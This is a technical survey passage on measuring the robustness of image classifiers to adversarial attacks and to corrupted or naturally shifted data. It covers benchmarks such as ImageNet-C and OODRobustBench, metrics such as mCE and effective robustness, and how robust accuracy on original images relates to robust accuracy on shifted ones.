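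Training such networks for longer raised their average score but lowered their worst-case score, because they became less resistant to elastic attacks. Elastic attacks were the hardest type overall, and no model on the leaderboard averaged more than 38.5 against them. The three models with the best worst-case scores were about 72% accurate on clean images, compared with 89% and 92% for the two with the best average scores.

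### Attacks unseen in training

Croce and Hein tested whether training on several norms also helps against attacks that are not limited by those norms. They used eight such attacks: changes to a few pixels, patches, frames around the picture, fog, snow, Gabor noise (a striped pattern), elastic distortions and changes to the JPEG encoding. All the networks had the same architecture. The lowest scores in the table come from these tests.

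| Training | Clean | Mean | Lowest | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity only | 81.9% | 30.5% | 5.1% | 2.0% |
| L2 only | 87.8% | 29.6% | 13.2% | 4.5% |
| L1 only | 83.5% | 34.9% | 20.6% | 8.6% |
| Three norms, worst-case loss | 80.1% | 39.7% | 32.7% | 15.3% |
| E-AT | 79.1% | 40.4% | 30.5% | 15.9% |

Training on several norms gave nearly double the best union score of the single-norm networks, but clean accuracy was about three to four points lower than the L1 network's. This is good evidence that some of the robustness carries over to new attacks. Even so, an attacker who could choose among the eight attacks would succeed on 84% of the images. Jiang and Singh report a union score of 26.1% for RAMP on a different set of unseen attacks, so the figures are not comparable.

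The union scores of the two multi-norm networks here are only about half their lowest individual scores. In the earlier comparison on three norms, the union score was less than two points below the lowest individual score for every method that trained on more than one norm. Models tend to resist attacks in all three norms on the same images, but they resist fog, patches and JPEG changes on different images. Adding an unfamiliar kind of attack can therefore lower a union score considerably, even if the model does fairly well against that attack alone.

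### How sizes and hard families shape the union score

A union score depends on the perturbation limit chosen for each attack family, and a single family often determines it. Croce and Hein's network trained only on L-infinity scored 6.3% both under L1 and on the union, so the other two families had no effect on its union score. If the evaluators had left out L1, or set its limit low enough, the union score could have been close to 48%.

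The perturbation sizes also determine which attack family is hardest to resist. After E-AT, the hardest norm was L-infinity for the large CIFAR-10 network and L1 for the ImageNet networks. Two union scores are comparable only if the families and all the sizes match. Tramèr and Boneh's 61.1% is not evidence of a better method than Croce and Hein's 44.0%, because Tramèr and Boneh used an L-infinity limit half as large and an L1 limit a third smaller, and left out L2. *S2O* reports results for two sets of L-infinity, L2 and L1 sizes: (2/255, 0.5, 12) and (8/255, 1.5, 12). This at least shows whether a method's lead depends on one choice of sizes.

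Dai and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which one attack is so strong that even the best possible model can only guess. With ten classes, every model's union score is then about 10% or lower, however much the models differ on other attacks. The ratios Dai and colleagues use correct for this, but they can make weak results look respectable. For example, a model with 2% accuracy scores 50 if the specialist has only 4%.

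Two attack families may also overlap more than expected. An L1 limit restricts the total change to an image but not how the attacker spreads it. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, reran L1 attacks with a cap on the change to each input value. On ordinarily trained models, caps of 32/255 or less preserved a median of 97% of the attacks' success over 18 combinations of attack, model and dataset. For one CIFAR-100 model, a cap of 2/255 did not reduce the success of one attack. Every change that attack made also lay within the usual L-infinity limit of 8/255, so an L1 test added little for that model. Results varied more for adversarially trained models.

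Like any accuracy measured with attacks, a union score is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a weak attack in the hardest family can inflate it. Maini and colleagues saw this on MNIST when they searched for good training settings. Nearly all their networks kept more than 50% accuracy against gradient-based attacks in all three norms, but after they added one gradient-free L1 attack, only about 10% of the networks from worst-case training stayed above 40%.

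## Accuracy of robust models on shifted data

In every test so far, an attacker chooses the change to each image that is most likely to make the classifier mislabel it. Fog, a cheap lens or a new source of photographs also changes the classifier's input, but these changes are not chosen to exploit its weaknesses. To measure accuracy under such a distribution shift, an evaluator runs the classifier once on each image in a changed test set and counts the correct labels.

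Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, contrast this with robust accuracy. Let C be a collection of changes c that images undergo in practice, and let P be the share of test images for which a statement is true. They measure

$$\text{accuracy on changed data}=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[P\left(F(c(x))=y\right)\right]$$

Accuracy on shifted data is defined like robust accuracy, but with an average over changes instead of the minimum. Suppose a classifier mislabels each image under exactly one of a hundred equally likely changes. Its average accuracy is 99%, but its accuracy against an attacker who can pick any of the hundred is 0%.

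The changes in shifted data are usually large enough for anyone to notice, and every model is tested on the same images. This gives the model's exact accuracy on the test set, whereas an attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. It also takes less computation, since the most common test needs 75 predictions per image, while AutoAttack can need thousands of queries.

### Corruption benchmarks

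Hendrycks and Dietterich built the standard tests, CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, by damaging ordinary test images with a computer. They used 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity each:

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot (from the graininess of light), impulse (from bit errors) |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
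| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

They ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, and supply four extra ones, one for each group, for further experiments.

The simplest score, which RobustBench uses, is the average accuracy over all 75 combinations of type and severity. The original score is the mean corruption error (mCE), which compares a model f with a baseline model f₀. If E is the error rate for corruption c at severity s, then

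$$\text{mCE}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{c,s}(f)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{c,s}(f_0)}$$

Papers usually multiply the result by 100, and lower scores are better. The baseline on ImageNet-C is AlexNet, which therefore scores 100, while a ResNet-50 scores 76.7.

Average accuracy and mCE can rank two models differently. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) compared an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one on CIFAR-10-C, using the ordinary network as the baseline. The adversarially trained network had higher average accuracy (81.0% against 77.3%) but a worse mCE (108 against 100), because mCE divides by the baseline's error and so gives great weight to corruptions the baseline handles well. On brightened images, its error was 13.0%, against the baseline's 5.1%. That is less than eight points of accuracy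 lost, but about 2.6 times the error. On glass blur, its error was 19.8%, against the baseline's 43.2%, which is a gain of 23 points of accuracy but only roughly halves the error. Without brightness, the adversarially trained network's mCE would have been about 98.

Even the file format can affect the result. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested an ImageNet network trained on noisy images. Under the most severe Gaussian noise, it was 57% accurate when they added the noise in memory and 10% accurate on the published ImageNet-C files, which also contain light JPEG compression. People can hardly see the difference between the two versions. Scores on the files are therefore not comparable with scores on corruptions applied in memory.

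### Natural shifts

A corruption benchmark starts from the original test images, so the objects, backgrounds and camera angles stay the same. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call such shifts synthetic, and call a shift natural if nobody has modified the images. Common natural tests include:

| Test set | How it differs from the usual test set |
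|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, collected to reproduce the ImageNet test set |
| ObjectNet | Objects in varied scenes and from unusual viewpoints |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 classes |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a particular ResNet-50 misclassified |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, YTBB-Robust | Groups of neighbouring video frames |
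| CIFAR-10.1 | Newly collected images for the CIFAR-10 classes |
| CINIC-10 | CIFAR-10 classes, with images from another source |

Results on ImageNet-A and the video tests need careful interpretation. ImageNet-A contains only images that one network misclassified, so accuracy on it is close to chance for models that are less accurate than a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and rises rapidly for more accurate models. It can hardly distinguish between adversarially trained models in the lower range. The video tests count a model as correct only if it labels all of about 20 neighbouring frames correctly. This makes them a mild worst-case test in which the variation comes from ordinary movement instead of an attacker.

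### Effective robustness

A model that is more accurate on ordinary images is usually more accurate on shifted ones too. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that most of the improvement on corrupted images from AlexNet to ResNet came from better accuracy on clean images. Corruption errors fell a good deal, but the additional errors that corruption caused, relative to AlexNet's, hardly changed.

Taori and colleagues separate the two with a measure called effective robustness. They first plot the accuracy of ordinary models on the standard test set against their accuracy on the shifted one. After rescaling both accuracies by the function log(p/(1 − p)), they fit a straight line. The line gives β(x), the shifted accuracy to expect from an ordinary model with standard accuracy x. A model's effective robustness is its distance above the line:

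$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

where acc₁ is standard accuracy and acc₂ is shifted accuracy.

Taori and colleagues compare two example models. Model A has 80% standard accuracy and 75% shifted accuracy, and model B has 90% and 76%. Suppose the line predicts a shifted accuracy of 68% for model A and 80% for model B. Model A's effective robustness is then 75 − 68 = +7 points, and model B's is 76 − 80 = −4 points, although B is slightly more accurate on the shifted data.

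A model's effective robustness can rise even when its accuracy falls on both the standard and shifted test sets. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, which is the model's shifted accuracy minus that of the model it came from. If model A came from adversarially training an ordinary network with 90% standard and 80% shifted accuracy, its relative robustness is 75 − 80 = −5 points. Model A lies above the line, so its effective robustness is positive, but the original network is more accurate on both test sets. A useful defence needs positive effective robustness and positive relative robustness.

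### Adversarially trained models under natural shifts

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models, including 78 ordinary ones and 86 with some measure meant to improve robustness, such as adversarial training. A line relating accuracy on ImageNet to accuracy on ImageNetV2 fits the ordinary models almost perfectly, and hardly any of the robustness measures lifted a model above it. The main exceptions were models trained on far more data, and the best of these only reduced the drop in accuracy from the usual 8.6 points to 7.5.

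Adversarial training did better on the video tests. The adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 points on YTBB-Robust. This makes sense because neighbouring frames differ by small changes, much as an image and its attacked copy do. But the average relative robustness of the ResNet-50 models was −8.5 and −0.7 points respectively. They lost less accuracy than ordinary networks between the chosen frame and its worst neighbour, but started so much lower that they still did worse on the worst frames.

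Renditions are the most favourable shift for robust models. One adversarially trained model, which also had internal denoising layers, had an effective robustness of 22.7 points on ImageNet-R and a relative robustness of 5.7 points. Adversarial training doesn't always improve accuracy on renditions. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) reports results for networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes, with small perturbations for the adversarial training. Ordinary, L-infinity and L2 training all gave 33.2% accuracy on the matching part of ImageNet-R.

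Robustness to synthetic changes was generally a poor guide to robustness under natural shifts. Excluding the ordinary models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to attacks. The attacks were weaker than is usual for ImageNet, with L-infinity limits of 0.5/255 and 2/255 and L2 limits of 0.1 and 0.5. Tests at the usual sizes might rank the models differently, but the ranking would have to change greatly for robustness to attacks to become a useful predictor.

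### Corruptions that adversarial training helps with, and those it makes worse

The effect of adversarial training on accuracy on corrupted images depends mainly on the type of corruption. The table shows some of Yin and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over the five severities. It compares an ordinary network, an adversarially trained one, one trained on images with random Gaussian noise, and one trained with AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations. They removed the brightness and contrast changes from AutoAugment because CIFAR-10-C includes those corruptions.

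| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Gaussian noise | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 96.3% | 87.3% | 93.7% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 82.8% | 92.3% | 78.3% |
| Impulse noise | 54.3% | 68.8% | 83.1% | 85.6% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| Defocus blur | 84.6% | 83.6% | 83.7% | 92.3% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 85.3% | 89.8% | 70.7% |
| JPEG compression | 80.1% | 85.4% | 90.8% | 81.4% |
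| Brightness | 94.9% | 87.1% | 92.4% | 96.4% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% | 57.0% | 95.3% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | 71.9% | 94.6% |
| Average of all 15 types | 77.3% | 81.0% | 82.9% | 86.1% |

Adversarial training raised accuracy by about 15 points on noise and 23 on glass blur, and lowered it by 17 points on fog. Ford and colleagues found a much larger loss on contrast, where the adversarially trained network was 55.3% accurate at the highest severity and the ordinary one 85.7%. Their figure for the ordinary network is higher than Yin and colleagues' average over all severities, so the two tests must have differed, although both found a loss.

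The average gain of 3.7 points does not hold on every dataset. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that ordinary L-infinity adversarial training can strongly lower accuracy on ImageNet-C, again especially on fog and contrast. It also reports accuracy losses on a corrupted version of MNIST. AutoAugment had the best average in the table without using attacks in training, so anyone who cares only about corruptions has an option that takes less compute than adversarial training.

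### The frequency explanation

Yin and colleagues explain the pattern by spatial frequency. Every image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies carry broad gradations of light and colour, and high frequencies carry fine detail. Random noise has a larger share of high frequencies than photographs do, and many kinds of blur remove or alter high frequencies. Fog and contrast changes mostly affect low frequencies. The researchers hypothesise that adversarial training and noise training both teach a network to ignore fine detail and rely on low frequencies. This helps when a corruption damages the fine detail and hurts when it changes the low frequencies.

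Three experiments support the hypothesis:

- *Single waves.* Yin and colleagues added one wave pattern at a time to CIFAR-10 images, always with an L2 length of 4. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network did far better at high frequencies but worse at the very lowest.
- *Bands of noise.* They then added random noise with an L2 length of 8. When they confined it to a narrow band of the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the adversarially trained one. With high-frequency noise, the adversarially trained network did much better.
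- *A filter.* They trained a network without attacks but with a filter in front of it that removed high frequencies. Compared with the ordinary network, its accuracy rose from 56.8% to 87.7% on glass blur and fell from 90.0% to 81.9% on fog and from 82.3% to 69.2% on contrast.

The filter is the most convincing of the three because it produces the same pattern of gains and losses without adversarial training.

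The explanation works less well for low frequencies. Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise with the same frequencies as fog, which should have helped against fog if frequency were all that mattered. Instead, accuracy fell from 96.1% to 90.9% on the lightest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% on the heaviest. They suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because low frequencies carry most of the information in photographs. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, later found that the frequencies a network is sensitive to depend on its dataset, architecture and training, so the pattern on CIFAR-10 may not hold in the same form elsewhere.

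### Random noise and nearby adversarial examples

For Gaussian noise, there is a mathematical link between the two kinds of robustness. Ford and colleagues start with a linear classifier, whose decision boundary is flat. Add random noise with standard deviation σ to every value of an image, and let μ be the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. The L2 distance from the clean image to the nearest error is then

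$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33 and the nearest error is 0.23 away. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is much further from the original, at 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54. Random noise spreads its length over 3,072 directions, only one of which leads straight to the boundary, while an attacker can put the whole change into that direction.

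The boundary of a neural network is not flat, but Ford and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks nearly followed the formula. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors somewhat further from clean images than the formula predicts. They concluded that adversarial examples are no stranger than the errors networks make in noise. Any method that moves errors further from clean images should also reduce errors in noise, which fits the improved accuracy on noise in Yin and colleagues' tests.

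The same formula shows why a noise test cannot replace an attack. A linear classifier would have no errors within the customary L2 limit of 0.5 only if its error rate in this noise were below about one in 3.5 million. At an error rate of one in a thousand, the nearest error would be 0.31 away, well within the limit. A test with a few noisy copies of each image would find almost no errors in either case. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites earlier proofs that a network can withstand random noise and remain vulnerable to attacks.

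Noise is more useful as a check on suspicious claims. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already shown to rely on gradient masking, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. A defence that is said to resist attacks but does no better in noise therefore deserves a closer look. The check is not decisive, because Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network does resist small L-infinity changes yet showed no improvement in noise. Ford and colleagues attribute this to a decision boundary that is far from flat.

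### Smaller training perturbations

Much of the disagreement about whether adversarial training improves accuracy on corrupted images comes from the perturbation size used in training. Earlier studies mostly tested existing robust models, which had been trained for the customary attack limits. Kireev and colleagues instead varied the size. On CIFAR-10-C, a ResNet-18 reached 74.5% average accuracy with ordinary training, 82.7% with L-infinity training at 1/255, and 73.8% at the customary 8/255. Comparing only the 8/255 model with ordinary training would suggest that adversarial training does not help.

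L2 training shows how the best size depends on the corruption:

| L2 size in training | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1% | 59.6% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 78.4% |
| Glass blur | 56.6% | 62.7% | 77.2% | 81.5% | 76.7% |
| JPEG compression | 79.3% | 86.0% | 90.2% | 86.7% | 81.5% |
| Brightness | 93.3% | 93.2% | 92.0% | 85.4% | 79.0% |
| Contrast | 76.4% | 72.3% | 63.5% | 50.5% | 44.0% |
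| Fog | 88.5% | 86.7% | 77.5% | 61.5% | 54.1% |
| Average of all 15 types | 74.6% | 78.2% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 73.7% |

Average accuracy is highest at a perturbation size of 0.1, a fifth of the customary L2 limit. Above that, accuracy on noise and glass blur changes little at first, but clean accuracy falls, and accuracy on mild corruptions such as brightness falls with it. Accuracy on fog and contrast falls from the smallest size onwards, so choosing the size carefully reduces these losses but doesn't remove them.

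Kireev and colleagues chose the sizes based on results on the test corruptions, which could have inflated the method's results. When they chose again using the four extra corruptions, they got the same size in five of six cases, and in the sixth the test accuracy did not change.

The gains were much smaller on 100 ImageNet classes. Average accuracy on corrupted images rose from 47.5% with ordinary training to 47.7% with L-infinity training and 48.4% with L2 training. L2 training slightly reduced accuracy on light corruptions, from 70.9% to 70.1% at the lowest severity, but raised it on heavy ones, from 25.4% to 27.9% at the highest. Reporting only the highest severity would therefore show a gain of 2.5 points, compared with 0.9 on the full benchmark. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) reports only that severity for ImageNet-C, in line with earlier work on adapting models during testing.

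Other ways of altering the training images were more effective. AugMix, which blends several randomly transformed copies of an image, reached 86.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and 52.3% on the 100 ImageNet classes. Adding a variant of adversarial training that perturbs the network's internal layers raised these to 88.5% and 54.8%. It is therefore reasonable to combine adversarial training that uses small perturbations with such methods, though it is a weak substitute for them on ImageNet.

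### How much of the gain is clean accuracy

Croce and colleagues measured the accuracy of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 models on CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-10.1 and CINIC-10, without any attack. Models with higher robust accuracy on the original test set tended to be more accurate on all three shifted sets. On CIFAR-10-C, robust models, particularly those trained for L2 robustness, were often significantly more accurate than ordinarily trained models.

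Croce and colleagues note that models with higher robust accuracy often have higher clean accuracy too, and clean accuracy alone could explain why these models do better on shifted data. The trend may therefore not be evidence that resistance to attacks carries over to shifted data.

In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected 706 robust models and measured how well a straight line predicts their accuracy on shifted data from their clean accuracy. The table gives R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy between models that the line accounts for. The figures for ordinary models come from an earlier study.

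| Test | Ordinary models | Adversarially trained models |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| CINIC-10 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.00 | 0.84 |
| Glass blur | 0.32 | 0.96 |
| JPEG compression | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Fog | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Contrast | 0.86 | 0.70 |

Among adversarially trained models, clean accuracy predicts accuracy on most shifts very well, so robust accuracy can add little to the prediction. For example, a network by Xu and colleagues has lower robust accuracy than one by Wang and colleagues (64.7% against 70.8%), but slightly higher accuracy on both clean data (93.7% against 93.3%) and shifted data (77.2% against 76.0%). Much of the trend in RobustBench is therefore probably due to clean accuracy.

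In the Gaussian noise row, ordinary networks with the same clean accuracy can differ widely in accuracy under noise, whereas adversarially trained ones tend to do about equally well. This suggests that adversarial training reduces the variation. Among adversarially trained models, higher robust accuracy does not by itself seem to bring much more accuracy on shifted data.

### Large pre-trained models

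Researchers now often start from a large pre-trained network and give it a short period of adversarial training. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) is the broadest study of this approach. It covers 40 pre-trained networks, two forms of adversarial training at an L-infinity limit of 4/255, three ways of updating the weights and six small datasets. The study tested each of the 1,440 resulting models on clean images, on L-infinity, L2 and L1 attacks, and on a set of 11 common corruptions.

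With the most thorough training, models that ranked high on one test usually ranked high on the others, with an average rank correlation of 0.80 between tests. The correlation was higher for large networks (0.85) than for medium (0.68) or small ones (0.61). These averages include pairs such as L2 and L1 attacks, so they do not measure how closely results on attacks and corruptions agree. All the models had adversarial training, so the agreement may not extend to models without it. On two of the datasets, the best model scored above 80% on all five tests, so a model can do well on both attacks and corruptions, at least on fairly easy tasks.

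*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) measures a vision transformer's robustness to image corruption by relative degradation, the share of its clean accuracy that it loses on corrupted images. Before adversarial training, the pre-trained network was 86.8% accurate on CIFAR-10-C, losing 9.8% of its clean accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet-C with smaller images, it was 51.8% accurate and lost 36.0%. The paper's method, which updates only some of the weights, had lower relative degradation than full adversarial training on three of five benchmarks.

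Relative degradation is easy to misread, because a model with low clean accuracy has less accuracy to lose. A network that dropped from 60% to 55% would lose only 8.3% of its accuracy, so it would seem more robust on CIFAR-10-C than the pre-trained network, despite being almost 32 points less accurate on the corrupted images. Defences usually lower clean accuracy, so the measure tends to favour them. A paper that uses it should also report the accuracies.

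A more basic problem with pre-training on web images is that the test data may no longer be shifted. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION, a very large collection of web images, and easily found pictures with noise, blur, fog and compression like those in ImageNet-C. A model trained on such a collection may do well on ImageNet-C because it has seen the corruptions before. The team therefore designed six artificial distortions that rarely occur on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another cuts it into bent vertical lines.

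The 58 models tested scored similarly on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C but still differed widely on the new distortions. The best models matched or beat the best of 19 people tested in a laboratory, so human performance was no longer a safe upper limit. Comparisons between defences should keep the pre-training data the same. If one defence starts from a network trained on web images and the other from one trained on ImageNet alone, a difference on ImageNet-C may come from the pre-training.

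### Whether one test can replace the other

A model can have high accuracy on shifted data and still have no resistance to attacks. The table shows four CIFAR-10 models from the OODRobustBench tests. Shifted accuracy is the average of the results on natural shifts and on corruptions, and robust accuracy is measured under L-infinity attacks on the original test images.

| Model | Trained for | Clean | Shifted | Robust |
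|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | Attacks | 93.3% | 76.0% | 70.8% |
| Wong | Attacks | 83.3% | 65.0% | 43.3% |
| Diffenderfer | Corruptions | 96.6% | 83.5% | 1.0% |
| Kireev | Corruptions | 94.8% | 80.4% | 0.2% |

The two models trained for corruptions are the most accurate on shifted data, but they fail on nearly every attacked image and have lower robust accuracy than the two models trained for attacks. The last corruption-trained model comes from Kireev and colleagues, whose methods use adversarial training with small perturbations, so some adversarial training does not guarantee robustness to perturbations of the usual size.

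Testing a model against attacks does not replace testing it on shifted data. No one could have inferred from a high robust accuracy the 17-point loss on fog in Yin and colleagues' tests, or the average loss of 8.5 points on video frames among adversarially trained ResNet-50s. Among adversarially trained models, one can often predict shifted accuracy from clean accuracy alone, without running an attack.

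Ford and colleagues recommend that papers on defences report results on both adversarial attacks and corrupted images. A claim about security needs results under attack. A claim about reliability in bad weather needs separate results for fog and snow, because average accuracy over 15 corruptions can rise while accuracy on either of these falls. In either case, comparison with an ordinary network of the same design shows any accuracy lost through the defence. Poor results on corrupted images also matter for security when an attacker is free to make large changes, because someone who can add fog to a picture needs no gradients to fool a classifier that fails in fog.

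## Attacks on shifted data

A classifier in use may meet both problems at once. A camera takes a photograph in fog, for example, and someone then edits the file to make the classifier fail. To test this case, an evaluator takes a shifted test set, attacks each image within the usual norm limit, and counts the images that the classifier still labels correctly. If x′₁ to x′ₙ are the shifted images and y₁ to yₙ their labels, then

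$$\text{robust accuracy on shifted data}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{F(x'_i+\delta)=y_i\}$$

The perturbation limit applies to the attack's change to the shifted image, so the shift, such as added fog, does not count towards it. As on ordinary images, an attack gives only an upper bound on robustness.

### Why the separate tests do not give the answer

A network can keep its accuracy after a shift and still lose its robustness. Suppose the nearest adversarial example to a clear photograph is 10/255 away under L-infinity, and fog reduces that distance to 3/255. The network labels the foggy photograph correctly and withstands attacks of 8/255 on the clear one, so it passes separate tests for shifts and attacks. It fails when an attack of 8/255 is applied to the foggy photograph. If fog did this to every image, robust accuracy at 8/255 on the foggy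 test set would be zero. The separate tests show only that robust accuracy on shifted data is no higher than accuracy on the same data without an attack.

Two CIFAR-10 networks, one by Rade and a co-author and the other by Wu and colleagues, show a milder version of this. Rade's network scores 69.4% on shifted images without an attack and 60.9% on the original images under attack, while Wu's scores 69.8% and 60.1%. When Li and colleagues attacked the shifted images, Rade's network scored 35.1% and Wu's 38.2%.

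Robust accuracy also seems more sensitive to the data than clean accuracy is. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) describes experiments on altered versions of datasets, in which the images changed in appearance but not in meaning. Clean accuracy from ordinary training was stable across the versions, while robust accuracy from adversarial training varied. The researchers trained a new network on each version, so the variation arose without the mismatch between training and test data that a distribution shift adds.

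### The OODRobustBench tests

The largest study of attacks on shifted data is OODRobustBench, by Li and colleagues. Its 23 dataset shifts are the 15 standard corruptions, four natural shifts for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. Each corruption has five severities, so there are 79 shifted test sets for each model, plus the original. Li and colleagues created one of the natural sets, CIFAR-10-R, by shrinking drawings and other renditions from ImageNet-R to the size of CIFAR-10 images. It covers eight of the ten classes. The overall score is the mean of the corruption average and the natural-shift average, so the four natural sets count as much as the 75 corrupted ones.

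Running AutoAttack 80 times on every model would have taken too long, so Li and colleagues used MM5, which is about 32 times faster. On the original images, MM5's estimates of robust accuracy were on average 0.16 percentage points higher than AutoAttack's. On shifted images, its estimates were 0.1 to 0.4 points higher for the ten models they compared. Projected gradient descent with 100 steps overestimated robust accuracy by 1.5 to 5.6 points on the same shifted images, so the choice of attack matters as much on shifted images as on ordinary data.

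Six further tests change the threat model without shifting the underlying images. One attack uses the training norm with a larger limit, and one uses the other norm. Two use LPIPS to limit the perturbation, one alters colours and one moves pixels. These tests measure robustness to attacks unseen in training, so they don't directly measure robustness on shifted images.

The study covers 706 models and about 60,700 evaluations. Li and colleagues took 187 of the models from RobustBench and other published work and trained the rest themselves. All but 15 belong to three groups:

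| | CIFAR-10, L-infinity | CIFAR-10, L2 | ImageNet, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 396 | 239 | 56 |
| Perturbation size | 8/255 | 0.5 | 4/255 |
| Average loss of robust accuracy on shifted images | 18 points | 20 points | 27 points |
| Average loss under unseen attacks | 18 points | 42 points | 22 points |

The paper's headline losses of 18, 31 and 24 points are averages of the last two rows, so they are larger than the loss from shifted images for the L2 models and smaller than that loss for the ImageNet models.

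The losses vary widely between shifts. For the CIFAR-10 models trained against L-infinity attacks, the average loss was 8 or 9 points under Gaussian and shot noise, 30 under fog, 32 under reduced contrast and 38 on CIFAR-10-R.

More robust models lose more percentage points of robust accuracy on shifted data. The most robust CIFAR-10 network, by Wang and colleagues, fell from about 71% to 44%, and a much less robust one by Wong and colleagues fell from 43% to 25%. Li and colleagues describe this as diminishing returns. Wang's network kept a slightly larger share of its robust accuracy, though, 63% compared with 58% for Wong's.

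Much of the loss in robust accuracy may reflect the extra mistakes that models make on shifted images without any attack. Wong's network lost 18 points of ordinary accuracy on the shifted images and 18 points of robust accuracy. The most robust ImageNet model lost 33 and 36 points respectively. Wang's network lost 17 and 26, so for that model the shift also seems to have made correctly labelled images easier to attack.

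### The linear relation

Robust accuracy on the original images predicts robust accuracy on shifted ones surprisingly well. Croce and colleagues had already found a clear positive correlation when they ran AutoAttack on RobustBench models with CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-10.1 and CINIC-10. On the OODRobustBench website, Li and colleagues object that this analysis covered only three shifts and 39 models, all of them ResNets or the closely related WideResNets. A linear relation among such similar models is unsurprising and may not hold for others. In their own larger study, Li and colleagues tested far more varied models, and the relation still held for most shifts.

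For each shift, they fitted a line of the form

$$\text{shifted robust accuracy}=a+b\times\text{original robust accuracy}$$

The table gives some of the lines for CIFAR-10 models trained for L-infinity robustness. Each prediction is for a model with 60% robust accuracy on the original images. The last two columns give R², first for the main collection and then for published models alone.

| Shift | Slope b | Intercept a | Prediction | R², main collection | R², published models |
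|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.98 | −2.7 | 56% | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| JPEG compression | 0.90 | −1.1 | 53% | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.82 | −8.6 | 41% | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.68 | 4.4 | 45% | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Impulse noise | 0.65 | 2.7 | 42% | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| CINIC-10 | 0.61 | −2.9 | 34% | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Contrast | 0.39 | −5.1 | 18% | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| CIFAR-10-R | 0.25 | −4.6 | 10% | 0.93 | 0.88 |

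The slope is the gain in robust accuracy on shifted images that comes with each extra point on the original images. Ten more points on the original images come with almost ten more on brightened images, but only about four more on images with reduced contrast. For fog on ImageNet, the same ten points come with about one more.

The line fits the noise results much less well among published models (last column), explaining only about a third of the variation under Gaussian noise and a quarter under impulse noise. Li and colleagues trained many of the models in the main collection themselves, including fairly weak ones, so that collection covers a wider range. Some decline is expected among published models, because a narrower range leaves less variation for the line to explain, but anyone choosing between two good defences is working within that narrower range. The line still fits the overall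 score well among published models, with an R² of 0.97, so the average over many shifts is much easier to predict than the result for one kind of noise.

Clean accuracy cannot replace robust accuracy in these predictions. Li and colleagues found no evident correlation between clean accuracy on the original images and robust accuracy on shifted ones for CIFAR-10, and only a weak one for ImageNet. Two models with the same clean accuracy can differ greatly in robust accuracy because the models trade one for the other to different degrees.

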